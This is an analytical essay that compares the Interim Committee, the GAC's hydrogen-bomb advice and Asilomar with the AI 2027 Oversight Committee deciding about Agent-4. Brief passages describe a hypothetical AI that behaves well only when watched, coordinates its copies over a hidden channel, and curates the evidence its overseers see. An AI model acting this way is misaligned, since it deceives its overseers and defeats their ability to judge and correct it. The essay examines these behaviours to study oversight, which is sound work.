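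### Executives voting on their own product

The company's leaders on the Oversight Committee most resemble the Asilomar organizers, but they have much more at stake. A biologist could postpone one experiment without losing the laboratory, whereas OpenBrain's entire research programme runs on Agent-4, and the leaders' wealth and standing depend on the company staying ahead.

The government members aren't neutral either. The White House has just told the public that it has brought OpenBrain under control, and ordering an emergency stop would cast doubt on that claim. *AI 2027* also says that officials are scared but that it isn't "cool" to admit it. If several members hide the same fear, each may take the others' calm as a reason to vote to continue. The committee expands in November, and *AI 2027* describes it then as full of people with big egos and "more than their share of conflicts".

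Real companies now face a version of this choice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI construction as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market depending on AI. Any executive asked to stop would have to consider that. Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" once you understand the stakes.

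These statements suggest that executives wouldn't all vote to continue out of greed. But the executives are asking for restraint across the whole field, and the Oversight Committee can only slow OpenBrain. An executive could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still vote against slowing down alone. It is also much easier to publicly ask someone else to act than to cast a vote that takes effect the next morning.

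One could bar the company's leaders from voting, but they and their staff understand the system best. The GAC largely avoided this problem because the government owned the weapons programme and many of the leading experts had returned to universities after the war. OpenBrain's few alignment researchers are all employees. The outsiders who join them after the vote to slow down also reduce groupthink, but they would have been more useful a month earlier, advising the people who voted.

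### Seaborg's letter

Seaborg attended every GAC meeting during his term except the one on the Super, when he was in Sweden. On 14 October 1949, two weeks before that meeting, he wrote to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but was "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make it. He said he would need to hear good arguments before he found "sufficient courage to recommend not going toward such a program".

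In the letter, Seaborg leaned in favour but was still open to persuasion. His later account was firmer. He wrote that he had reluctantly concluded the country should proceed because the Soviet Union was certain to do so, whereas in the letter he had only asked whether there was a race. Galison and Bernstein report that he told an interviewer in 1976 he had used a conciliatory tone because he hoped to persuade Oppenheimer, so the letter may understate his support at the time.

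Seaborg also had an institutional interest. In the same letter he urged the General Advisory Committee (GAC) to "heartily endorse" a large reactor that Lawrence wanted to build near Berkeley, Seaborg's own university. The reactor would supply neutrons, which can be used to make tritium for the Super, but Seaborg argued that it would be worth building even without that use. The GAC recommended a neutron project in its report, but it suggested giving the design work to a different laboratory, Argonne, and the majority insisted that the reactors were not a step towards the Super.

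Oppenheimer apparently never presented Seaborg's letter at the meeting, though some members may have seen it beforehand. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he testified that the committee had not known Seaborg's opinion. The government's lawyer then showed him the letter. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that his statement was untrue and said he had not remembered the letter.

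Galison and Bernstein doubt that such mild support would have changed anyone's mind. Seaborg suspected that he might have joined Fermi and Rabi in proposing an international pledge if he had attended. He made that guess long afterwards, and it fits his letter only if the meeting would have changed his mind. A ninth member arguing for the programme would at least have made it harder for the others to report that nobody would endorse it.

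### How eight people came to agree

Several members reached the GAC's conclusion only days or hours before they signed it. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed a statement that nobody should ever produce it. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, noted that in the discussion on Saturday 29 October Conant was flatly opposed on moral grounds and Rowe agreed. Buckley saw no moral difference between a given destructive power and a multiple of it. Fermi thought the country should explore the weapon and decide separately whether to use it, and Lilienthal placed Rabi "completely on [the] other side" from Conant. By Sunday all of them opposed an all-out effort.

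Oppenheimer and others gave Conant much of the credit for the report's opposition to the Super. Lilienthal thought it might have favoured the bomb without him. In a 1957 interview, Oppenheimer suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake. The members had known one another for years, and Conant's standing as president of Harvard gave his views extra weight.

The conclusion may still be right. Conant may have had the better argument, and a committee that couldn't change its members' minds would have little reason to meet. But if one person persuades several others, their signatures partly reflect his judgement, so eight signatures are weaker evidence to an outsider than eight separate opinions would be.

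### What the GAC's 6–2 division was about

All eight GAC members present opposed an all-out effort on the Super, so their 6–2 division was not a vote of six against and two in favour. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* calls the opposition unanimous, which is accurate for those who attended but leaves out Seaborg.

The General Advisory Committee's members divided only over how binding their renunciation of the hydrogen bomb should be. Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley wanted it to be unconditional. Fermi and Rabi wanted it to depend on the Soviet response to a shared pledge, and were open to reconsidering if Moscow refused. Their moral language was at least as strong as the majority's. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

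Galison and Bernstein regard Fermi and Rabi's minority position as a middle way between the majority and the Super's supporters. They criticise both groups for failing to explain their disagreement. Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that America would need the weapon if the Soviets built one, but they did not say whether the reasons were military, diplomatic or psychological.

Although the majority had written "never", Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the members had told the AEC their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. He also admitted that the statement he signed opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

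The Oversight Committee doesn't divide the way the GAC did in either branch of AI 2027. To do so, it would have to agree unanimously to stop using Agent-4, then split over whether OpenBrain could start again if DeepCent refused to stop. Even the cautious majority votes only to reassess. The closest real parallel to the committee's split over whether to proceed is among the AEC's five commissioners, who divided 3–2 against the Super.

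### The arithmetic of ten votes

In a committee of ten, one changed vote turns 6–4 into a tie, and two reverse the result. If one of the six were away, as Seaborg was, the vote would be 5–4, and one changed vote would reverse it.

The usual reason for trusting a majority is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with one correct answer. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and larger groups do worse.

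The calculation for ten members is similar, except that an even number allows ties. If each member is right with probability 0.7, the chance that exactly *k* of the ten are right is C(10,*k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(10−*k*), where C(10,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten. Adding the results for six through ten gives about an 85% chance of a right majority. There is a 10% chance of a tie and a 5% chance of a wrong majority. Settling ties by coin toss would raise the 85% to 90%, exactly the figure for nine members. The tenth vote matters only when the other nine split 5–4, and it then overturns right majorities as often as wrong ones.

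The 85% figure assumes that members judge independently, which fails in practice. If all ten follow one briefing that points the right way 70% of the time, their chance of being right falls from 85% to 70%, the same as one member's.

Partial dependence can be nearly as damaging. Suppose the company held five of the ten seats and its members always voted together, while the other five judged for themselves. If the bloc is wrong, the others can at most force a tie. The chance of a correct majority is again about 70%, so the five independent members add almost nothing. The split of seats between company and government, which AI 2027 leaves open, therefore matters a lot.

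An adversary could make things worse by using misleading evidence to push *p*, each member's chance of being right, below one half. If *p* were 40%, ten independent members would reach a correct majority only 17% of the time and a wrong one 63% of the time. Adding members would not help. The committee is in roughly this position in the race branch after Agent-5 begins choosing the evidence its members see.

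The theorem also assumes that members agree on what counts as the right answer. Whether Agent-4 is hostile has a correct answer, but whether a given chance of takeover is worth accepting to stay ahead of China depends partly on what each member values. A majority can be well informed about the first question and still accept a risk that the minority, or the public, would refuse.

The size of the majority affects how likely it is to be right. Suppose Agent-4 was equally likely to be safe or hostile before the vote, and each member votes on that question alone and is independently right 70% of the time. A 6–4 vote for "safe" then leaves about a 16% chance that the four are right. Each vote of the margin multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a margin of two gives odds of 49 to 9 in favor of "safe". A 16% risk might be acceptable for a routine business decision, but it is very high for an AI takeover.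 Getting it below 1% would take an 8–2 vote. On the same assumptions, there would be only about one chance in 900 that all eight GAC signatories were wrong, but Lilienthal's notes give strong reason not to believe that figure.

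## What each body was asked and what it was told

Ten people can only vote on the question put to them, and whoever words that question also influences which facts they ask for. The Interim Committee's written brief did not mention using the bomb. As the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes it, Stimson wanted a report on "temporary war controls and later publicity" and recommendations on research, controls and laws for the years after the war. But according to the Department of Energy's history, the committee's job included recommending "the proper use of atomic weapons in wartime". Both may be right if the job grew after May. Neither account includes a request to consider whether the United States should use the bomb at all.

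### How to use the bomb

On 31 May 1945 the committee and its guests met from 10:00 to 1:15 and from 2:15 to 4:15. According to Burr, they discussed the stages of the project, secrecy, whether to inform the Soviet Union, cooperation with "like-minded" countries, the bomb's effect on Japan and the problem of "undesirable scientists". Only the discussion of the bomb's effect on Japan concerned the coming attack, and the note-taker headed it "Effect of the Bombing on the Japanese and Their Will to Fight", which takes the bombing for granted.

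Under that heading Oppenheimer described a column of light that would rise 10,000 to 20,000 feet, and neutrons that would endanger life within a radius of at least two-thirds of a mile. He thought several attacks at once would be feasible. Groves objected that the Americans would lose the chance to learn from each bomb before dropping the next, that the assembly crews would have to rush, and that the result might look too much like an ordinary air raid. After a long discussion of targets, Stimson concluded, according to a book passage copied on the blog Contrapunk (2015), that the United States could give no warning and "could not concentrate on a civilian area", but should make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested a war plant with workers' houses close around it, and Stimson agreed. The historian Barton Bernstein, whose work Burr summarises,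 calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the houses would hold women and children.

Other groups had already made much of the choice. In the spring of 1945 planners were considering six options, ranging from a demonstration before observers to an attack on a city without warning. Groves had also set up a separate Target Committee of officers and scientists, which by 12 May had recommended Kyoto, Hiroshima and three other targets. Its members wanted the first use to be "sufficiently spectacular" for the world to recognise the weapon's importance. On 1 June the Interim Committee acknowledged that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision". Stimson did overrule the officers on Kyoto, striking it from the list because of its history and culture.

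The committee heard little about the war the bomb was supposed to end. On 1 June the industrialists estimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build comparable plants, and the members concluded that America was three to ten years ahead. The estimate helped with postwar policy but had no bearing on whether Japan would surrender. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the scientists "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had been told that an invasion was inevitable. Malloy points out in *Four Days in May* that even Stimson had admitted in February 1945 that he had never studied the Pacific war as he had the war in Europe.

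Other officials were meanwhile working on those missing subjects. On 13 June Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, urged Truman to declare that the Japanese could keep their emperor. He expected the war to last longer without such a promise. On 18 June Truman and his military chiefs reviewed the plan to invade Japan, and the minutes mention the bomb only as "certain other matters". Three days later the Interim Committee confirmed its advice on the bomb. The invasion, the surrender terms and the bomb were possible substitutes for one another, but the committee was asked only about the bomb, and no single group compared all three systematically.

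The committee's choice of words may also have misled President Truman. He had received his first full briefing on 25 April, from a 23-page memorandum by Groves and a shorter one by Stimson, in a meeting of at most 45 minutes. According to Groves, he complained, "I don't like to read papers." On 25 July he wrote in his journal that "military objectives and soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman sincerely but mistakenly believed this, though he acknowledges that most scholars disagree. If Wellerstein is right, Truman had understood "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes" to mean only the war plant.

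### A demonstration, rejected over lunch

Ernest Lawrence of the Scientific Panel suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade the Japanese to surrender. The group discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. The discussion lasted at most an hour, the length of the lunch break. Members worried about a dud, a lost aircraft, American prisoners at the site and losing the weapon's shock value. They also doubted that an explosion over an uninhabited place would show what the bomb could do to a city. In a television interview years later, Groves (1963) gave surprise as his main reason against a demonstration. He thought the shock was one reason Japan surrendered so quickly.

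These objections don't all apply to the same proposal. Japanese commanders could shoot down the plane or move prisoners only if the Americans announced a place in Japan beforehand. Neither could happen on a neutral island with invited observers. A dud would be embarrassing anywhere, but there was much less reason to fear one from the plutonium bomb after the first test succeeded on 16 July. Groves estimated its yield at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more. The committee last met on 19 July, when only four of its eight members attended and they discussed postwar research and legislation.

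The objection about shock was better. Nobody could know how Japan's government would react to an explosion over an empty place, and a demonstration that failed to impress would have used up a scarce bomb. In a telegram on 23 July, Harrison promised one bomb of the tested type by about 6 August and the next around 24 August. But this objection was a reason to study a demonstration before rejecting it, and the committee asked for such a study only after it had given its advice.

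### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

On 2 June Arthur Compton told his staff at the Chicago laboratory about the Interim Committee's findings. The physicist James Franck and six colleagues then wrote the report that Seaborg signed, finishing it on 11 June, so they were answering a recommendation that already existed.

The Franck Report predicted that within ten years after the war, other countries might have bombs weighing less than a ton that could each destroy more than ten square miles of a city. The United States would be at a disadvantage because its people and industry were concentrated in a few large urban areas. The report proposed that America show the world the bomb without having used it in war, as part of an offer to renounce it. A passage reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) still allowed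 for using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved and perhaps after an ultimatum.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a cover note objecting that it ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save, and that if the bomb were not used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would bring. He urged Stimson to study the report, but Stimson may never have read it. Harrison sent Stimson a summary of its arguments on 26 June, five days after the committee had confirmed its recommendation. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, later described feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". The public did not see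 the report until May 1946, after censors had cut parts of it.

The Scientific Panel gave its own opinion on 16 June in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The paper first advised telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that the weapon might soon be ready, and inviting their suggestions about how to cooperate. It then described a division among the panel's colleagues, some of whom wanted a purely technical demonstration while others wanted the military use most likely to bring surrender. The panel's four members were closer to the second view. They could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

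That standard differs from the Franck group's. Franck and his colleagues wanted a demonstration mainly to make an international agreement possible, so it could have succeeded for them even if Japan fought on. The panel addressed the international side only briefly, reporting that some scientists expected military use to improve the chances of preventing war. It judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, but gave no estimate of whether bombing a city would do so.

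In its more modest last paragraph, the four physicists claimed "no special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Yet whether Japanese leaders would give in after watching an explosion was a political and military question. As physicists, they could tell the committee how bright the flash would be, but they knew no more about the chances of surrender than other well-informed Americans, and less than Grew.

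Ralph Bard, a member of the Interim Committee, had second thoughts, and on 27 June he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning two or three days before the attack. He wanted to protect America's standing as a "great humanitarian nation", and he felt that the Japanese government might be looking for a chance to surrender. His memorandum brought together subjects that the committee had considered separately, including Russia's intentions and the future of the emperor, but it had no visible effect. At the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories, 136 people signed a petition organised by the physicist Leo Szilard against atomic attacks unless Japan had first learned the detailed terms of peace and had a chance to surrender. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima.

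### Was the bombing a foregone conclusion?

Arthur Compton later recalled that it had seemed "a foregone conclusion that the bomb would be used". Stimson (1947) similarly wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the common objective throughout the war was to be the first to make an atomic weapon "and use it", and that nothing else could have justified the expense. But he also portrayed the use as a considered decision. He wrote that the committee had weighed a warning and a demonstration and found both impractical, and that he had independently reached the same conclusion. He called the destruction "our least abhorrent choice", a phrase *American Heritage* used to introduce its reprint, *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*.

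The article was a defense of the bombing rather than an impartial history. Conant, a member of the Interim Committee, had pressed Stimson to answer the growing criticism, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*. According to an account reposted by Bunk, McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's wartime assistant Harvey Bundy, wrote most of it from his father's memorandum, and Groves, Conant and several officials edited the draft. Its estimate of a million American casualties made an invasion look like a very bad alternative. Historians have argued ever since over whether anyone used such figures in 1945. Malloy questions whether the choice was only between an invasion and the bomb, and treats that framing as a claim Stimson and other defenders made after the war.

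When the government released wartime papers in 1963, the news report *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* concluded that the committee had assumed from the start that the bomb would be used and had never really weighed the opposing scientists' views. The historian Bernstein holds that Truman never questioned this assumption. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes the President's decision as one "not to override previous plans". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue instead that Truman chose between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Louis Morton, in the U.S. Army's history, also had no doubt that the decision was Truman's.

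Much of this disagreement is about Truman, and the committee's part is fairly clear. Alperovitz and Sherwin can be right that Truman had a real choice even if his advisers never set it out for him. He could also have been responsible for the bombing without having weighed it. The notes of 31 May point towards Bernstein's view of the committee, because members spent the formal session on effects and targets and disposed of the alternative, a demonstration, over a meal. The strongest evidence against that view is that they discussed a demonstration at all and later sent the question to the Scientific Panel. Nobody had forbidden them to recommend one, but they expected anyone who wanted a demonstration to prove that it would work.

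Under a 1943 agreement, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the bomb on a third country. On 4 July a British field marshal told the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which managed atomic cooperation between the allies, that his government agreed to its use on Japan. The Interim Committee had already recommended scrapping the consent rule. Groves later said nobody should expect to find a formal paper in which the President ordered the bomb dropped on a certain place after a certain date, because "that is not the way it was done". Wellerstein warns that Groves's recollections were self-justifying, but on this point they fit the rest of the record.

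### What the GAC heard and what it estimated

The AEC asked the General Advisory Committee a broader question. In his covering letter of 30 October 1949, Oppenheimer explained that the AEC wanted advice on whether it was "making all appropriate progress" in the country's defence, including whether to start an all-out effort on the Super. This breadth allowed members to oppose one weapon and propose others in the same document.

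For background, the General Advisory Committee heard from:

- the Counsellor of the State Department, then George Kennan
- a Dr. Henderson of the AEC's intelligence staff
- the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then General Omar Bradley
- the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the armed forces with the AEC
- the chairman of the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which analysed weapons for the Pentagon
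- General Norstad of the Air Force and Admiral Parsons of the Navy

The GAC's members also consulted the AEC's commissioners closely, which gave them the kind of diplomatic, intelligence and military views the Interim Committee mostly lacked. However, Oppenheimer listed nobody who spoke for the weapons laboratories. The physicists on the GAC could judge the technical work themselves, but that also meant nobody present had a professional duty to argue for the Super.

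Despite their refusal, the members believed that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The programme would need tritium, more theory to reduce very large uncertainties, engineering of the designs that looked hopeful, and tests of whether a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium. Members could not give a probability for any particular design. They also could not estimate the cost of a Super, and were unsure whether it would devastate more or less area per dollar than a fission bomb. They worried about radioactive contamination, and noted that a ship or submarine could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft.

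So expected failure was not the GAC's reason for rejecting the Super. The majority did write that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all", which is compatible with odds slightly above one half but sounds more pessimistic. The GAC based its odds on the designs known in 1949. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one in 1951, and the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, about three years after the meeting and well within the five years the GAC had estimated.

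The members' most important technical finding was that no experiment "short of actual test" would add much to their confidence that a design would work. Theory could help but couldn't settle the question, and it might take many tests to find a workable design or to establish that none existed. This ruled out the apparently moderate course of doing the research first and deciding about the weapon later. The members' proposed public statement would tell Americans that nobody could explore the Super without developing it and setting one off. On the Saturday, Fermi had wanted to explore the weapon and decide separately whether to use it. The finding may have helped change his mind, since it meant that exploring the weapon required building it, and he hoped nobody would have it.

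In the same document the GAC recommended a larger fission programme. It wanted the AEC to study at high priority how to process low-grade ore, build more separation plants and reactors, and use idle capacity. It also wanted the AEC to estimate the cost of expensive projects before dismissing them. Provided tests planned for 1951 went well, members strongly favoured "boosters", fission bombs in which a little fusion fuel supplies extra neutrons and makes the fission more efficient. Boosters need tritium, as the Super did, so new reactors could serve either programme. This is why the majority insisted that the reactors were not a step towards the Super.

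The GAC's members opposed the Super but supported making more fission bombs, which would also have meant more civilian deaths in a war. They distinguished the two on the grounds that the Super had no natural upper limit and could not be confined to military targets. Refusing the Super was easier because they believed the existing stockpile was enough for retaliation, so giving up the new weapon would not leave the country defenceless. They could also say what the AEC should do with the money and the physicists instead. They wanted the government to declassify enough about the Super to explain the decision to the public. The Interim Committee, by contrast, had recommended secrecy until the first bomb fell, and a secret demonstration would have made little sense.

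### Containment and the questions left out at Asilomar

The Asilomar organizers largely set their own question. Berg, Baltimore and Roblin had signed the July 1974 letter, which called for a meeting to review progress and "discuss appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards" of recombinant DNA. The conference kept to that purpose. Three working groups prepared drafts for the organizers' statement, one on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from higher organisms.

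In their summary statement Berg and his co-authors proposed four levels of containment. Each level added precautions to the one below.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that biologists can assess accurately and expect to be tiny | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that should not spread, cause disease or resist treatment more than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for steps that release droplets |
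| Moderate | A real probability of producing a harmful organism | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Possible severe harm to staff, the public or the environment | Air locks, showers, changes of clothes, treatment of air and waste, weakened bacteria and plasmids |

The Asilomar organizers assigned experiments to these levels largely by analogy. They required moderate containment and weakened hosts for DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Most DNA from cold-blooded animals could go into a low-risk laboratory with the safest host available. Cloning toxin genes would have to wait, as would growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product. Several permitted experiments also had to wait in practice, because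 nobody had yet built and tested the weakened bacteria.

Hardly any of this rested on measurements of harm. Nobody could point to an illness caused by recombinant DNA, and the organizers admitted that biologists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They gave this "ignorance" as the reason for caution, asked for research on it, and expected to relax the rules if the risks turned out smaller. Some eminent participants, including James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, doubted that detailed rules were needed. On the third evening, a group of lawyers explained how a court might hold scientists and their universities liable for an accident. Many who attended thought this did a lot to persuade the doubters.

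Baltimore told the opening session that the meeting would not deal with biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The participants included scientists from the Soviet Union, which was secretly building a large biological weapons programme.

Sheldon Krimsky argued in his history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists kept the issue within their own expertise by defining it as laboratory safety. Susan Wright was more critical in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that reducing a social problem to a technical one of containment served biologists who wanted to keep governing their own work. Benjamin Hurlbut, in a 2015 essay on Asilomar's legacy, focused more on the precedent, under which scientists decide which possible futures are realistic enough to discuss and the public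 is consulted later.

Berg answered the complaint in *Nature* in 2008, writing that the organizers had deliberately left these subjects out, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative, while safety was urgent. That is a fair defence of a meeting lasting three and a half days, which would probably have ended without any rules for the next experiment if it had also covered human gene therapy and weapons. It is a weaker defence of the invitation list, since a committee of molecular biologists was likely to find its own field's questions the most pressing. It also explains the omission of gene therapy, which nobody could yet perform, better than the omission of weapons, which governments had already agreed to ban.

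### Who supplied the evidence

The Oversight Committee of AI 2027 has to judge Agent-4 on circumstantial evidence, collected by a company that needs Agent-4 for its research and security. Of the three historical bodies, the Interim Committee depended most on the project it was judging. Groves's organisation supplied the committee's figures on readiness and cost, and the four scientists who reported on alternatives all held senior posts in the project. Even the dissenters' report reached Washington with a critical cover note from Arthur Compton, who was their boss and sat on the panel that rejected their proposal. None of this required bad faith, and Compton did recommend reading the report he passed on.

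The Asilomar organizers also relied on the people whose work they were regulating, and had few others to ask, but those colleagues disagreed openly in front of more than a hundred participants and a group of journalists. The GAC had more distance from its subject because it heard from outsiders and no sizable Super programme yet existed for it to depend on.

In the two nuclear cases, relevant papers also went astray, though no one plotted to hide them from the whole group. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report, and Oppenheimer apparently did not present Seaborg's letter at the meeting. The dissenters in AI 2027 get a better hearing, because a leak has made their memo famous and they can argue their case to the committee in person. But their evidence is harder to trust, because Agent-4 might behave well only when it is being watched, a problem that bombs and bacteria did not pose.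 The committee comes closest to independent evidence in the slowdown branch, after OpenBrain cuts the channel that Agent-4's copies had used to coordinate.

The committees also differed in what they could learn by waiting. For the Interim Committee, a few weeks' delay would have brought the result of the July test and perhaps better information about Japan. At Asilomar, more time could produce weakened bacteria and studies of how long they survived, and the organizers asked for both. The GAC thought that further study would never settle whether the Super worked, so it had less to learn by waiting. The Oversight Committee is closer to Asilomar, since more tests on Agent-4 could be informative. But the biologists had stopped the riskiest experiments while they looked for answers, whereas Agent-4 would keep working under the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes.

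## Advice, command and compliance

Members of the GAC could not stop work on the Super, and members of the Interim Committee could not order a bomb dropped or held back, because they could only advise. The right to give orders would have increased their formal power but would not have guaranteed obedience. Scientists have followed a body that had no power over them, and a company's staff have defeated a body that had all the legal power it needed.

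The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 appears to have the right to give orders, because its power comes from OpenBrain's contract with the government. The story barely tests whether anyone would obey them. A vote to continue requires no obedience, and in the slowdown branch OpenBrain's leaders seem to decide on the shutdown themselves.

### How the Super reached Truman

The GAC sent its report to the AEC on 30 October 1949. The AEC's five commissioners ran the weapons programme and ordinarily decided for themselves, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of bomb, but this time they referred the choice to Truman. On 9 November Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, told him on behalf of all five that the consequences of either choice were so far-reaching that they thought it their duty to bring him the problem. "We recognize fully that this decision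 is one for the President," they wrote.

The commissioners also had a practical reason to hurry. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that supervised the AEC, was preparing to act. Some of its members had just toured Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned eager for an immediate programme at the highest priority. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, planned a special closed meeting within weeks. The commissioners expected the argument to become public very soon and wanted Truman to speak first so that leaks and guesswork wouldn't shape it.

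The commissioners agreed on most of the facts. They shared the GAC's view of the odds of success and expected development to take at least three years. They thought that about ten Supers might release enough radioactivity to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, though they were waiting for a firmer answer. They doubted that the weapon would greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more fission bombs.

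Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Lilienthal argued that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to security problems and that the Super would make this worse. Smyth pointed out that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a full-speed programme. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first. If that failed or showed no early prospect of success, they favoured developing the weapon with the Defense Department's agreement and announcing it. The 3–2 split was therefore narrower than the count implies, because the two dissenters also wanted to try diplomacy first. Strauss hardened his position later in November, when he wrote to Truman on his own to urge development at the highest priority.

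The GAC's advice lost some of its force on its way to Truman. The commissioners attached its report, but Lilienthal wrote in his own statement that six members had recommended against the programme, and the joint memorandum described the other two as favouring a conditional pledge. A hurried reader could take this for a 6–2 split over the weapon itself. Truman may have read the documents hurriedly, as he had complained in 1945 that he didn't like reading papers.

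Strauss also thought the commissioners should wait for the views of the State and Defense Departments before writing to Truman. The others preferred to let the President collect those views himself. That was proper, but it meant that the military made its case later and separately, to people already under pressure to agree with it.

### The committee of three

The secret was already coming out. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had said on television that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one used on Japan, and the *Washington Post* reported his remark later that month. McMahon wrote to Truman, arguing that the country had to build the Super. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, told the Secretary of Defense that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be intolerable.

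Truman passed the AEC's memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Acheson on 14 November. He then asked Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him as a special committee of the National Security Council. Johnson supported the Super and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson in effect had the deciding vote.

The three met as a full committee only twice, on 22 December and 31 January. Johnson and Lilienthal clashed so badly at the first meeting that Acheson afterwards dealt with them separately. Acheson's own department was also divided. George Kennan, the diplomat whom the GAC had consulted, wrote a long paper against relying on such weapons, while Paul Nitze, who was replacing him as head of policy planning, favoured finding out whether the Super would work. Acheson sided with Nitze. In mid-January Johnson bypassed the committee and sent a paper by the Joint Chiefs directly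 to Truman, who told an aide that the paper made a lot of sense.

On the morning of 31 January 1950 the three agreed to recommend that the AEC determine whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, at a pace to be settled with the Defense Department, and that the government review its whole strategy at the same time. An earlier draft put off any decision on production until that review was finished, but Johnson had the passage removed. Lilienthal signed despite his objections. They took the paper to Truman, who saw them for about seven minutes. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the paper, Truman cut Lilienthal short to ask whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The same day he announced that he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen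 bomb.

Truman approved the programme ninety-three days after the GAC's report. Eleven of the fifteen people who took part in the GAC, the AEC or the committee of three had opposed the programme. Their majority had no effect, because each body advised the one above it and only the last body's paper reached Truman as a proposal for him to sign.

If the GAC was right that only a full test could show whether the weapon was feasible, Truman's order to find out was in practice an order to build one and set it off. The order sounded more modest because "continue" suggested that little had changed, and finding out whether a weapon is feasible sounds like research. In March Truman also approved preparations for producing the weapon in quantity.

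The AEC obeyed at once. Its commissioners had warned, however, that an all-out programme would need scientists' support, which was doubtful unless leading scientists understood and backed the policy. They were partly right, because Truman could command the AEC and, through it, the laboratories, but not university scientists. Hans Bethe, a Cornell professor who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, turned down an invitation to work on the Super in the autumn of 1949. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly asked the United States to promise never to use the weapon first. He joined the work after the Korean War broke out that June. Oppenheimer and Conant thought about resigning from the GAC but stayed, so the programme's best-known opponents remained its official advisers.

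### From the Interim Committee to the order of 25 July

The Interim Committee formally advised Stimson, who advised Truman. But Byrnes also told Truman about the committee's recommendation directly, at the White House on 1 June 1945, the day the members finished it. Byrnes later recalled that Truman reluctantly agreed because he could see no alternative.

Stimson made his own report to Truman on 6 June, passing on the committee's view that the United States should use the first bomb on Japan before telling the Soviet Union anything. According to his diary, he also worried that the ordinary bombing of Japanese cities would give the United States a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities, and that the Air Force would leave Japan so bombed out that the new weapon couldn't show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood. In raising the second worry, Stimson was assuming that the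 United States would use the atomic bomb, and the committee's advice did not challenge that assumption.

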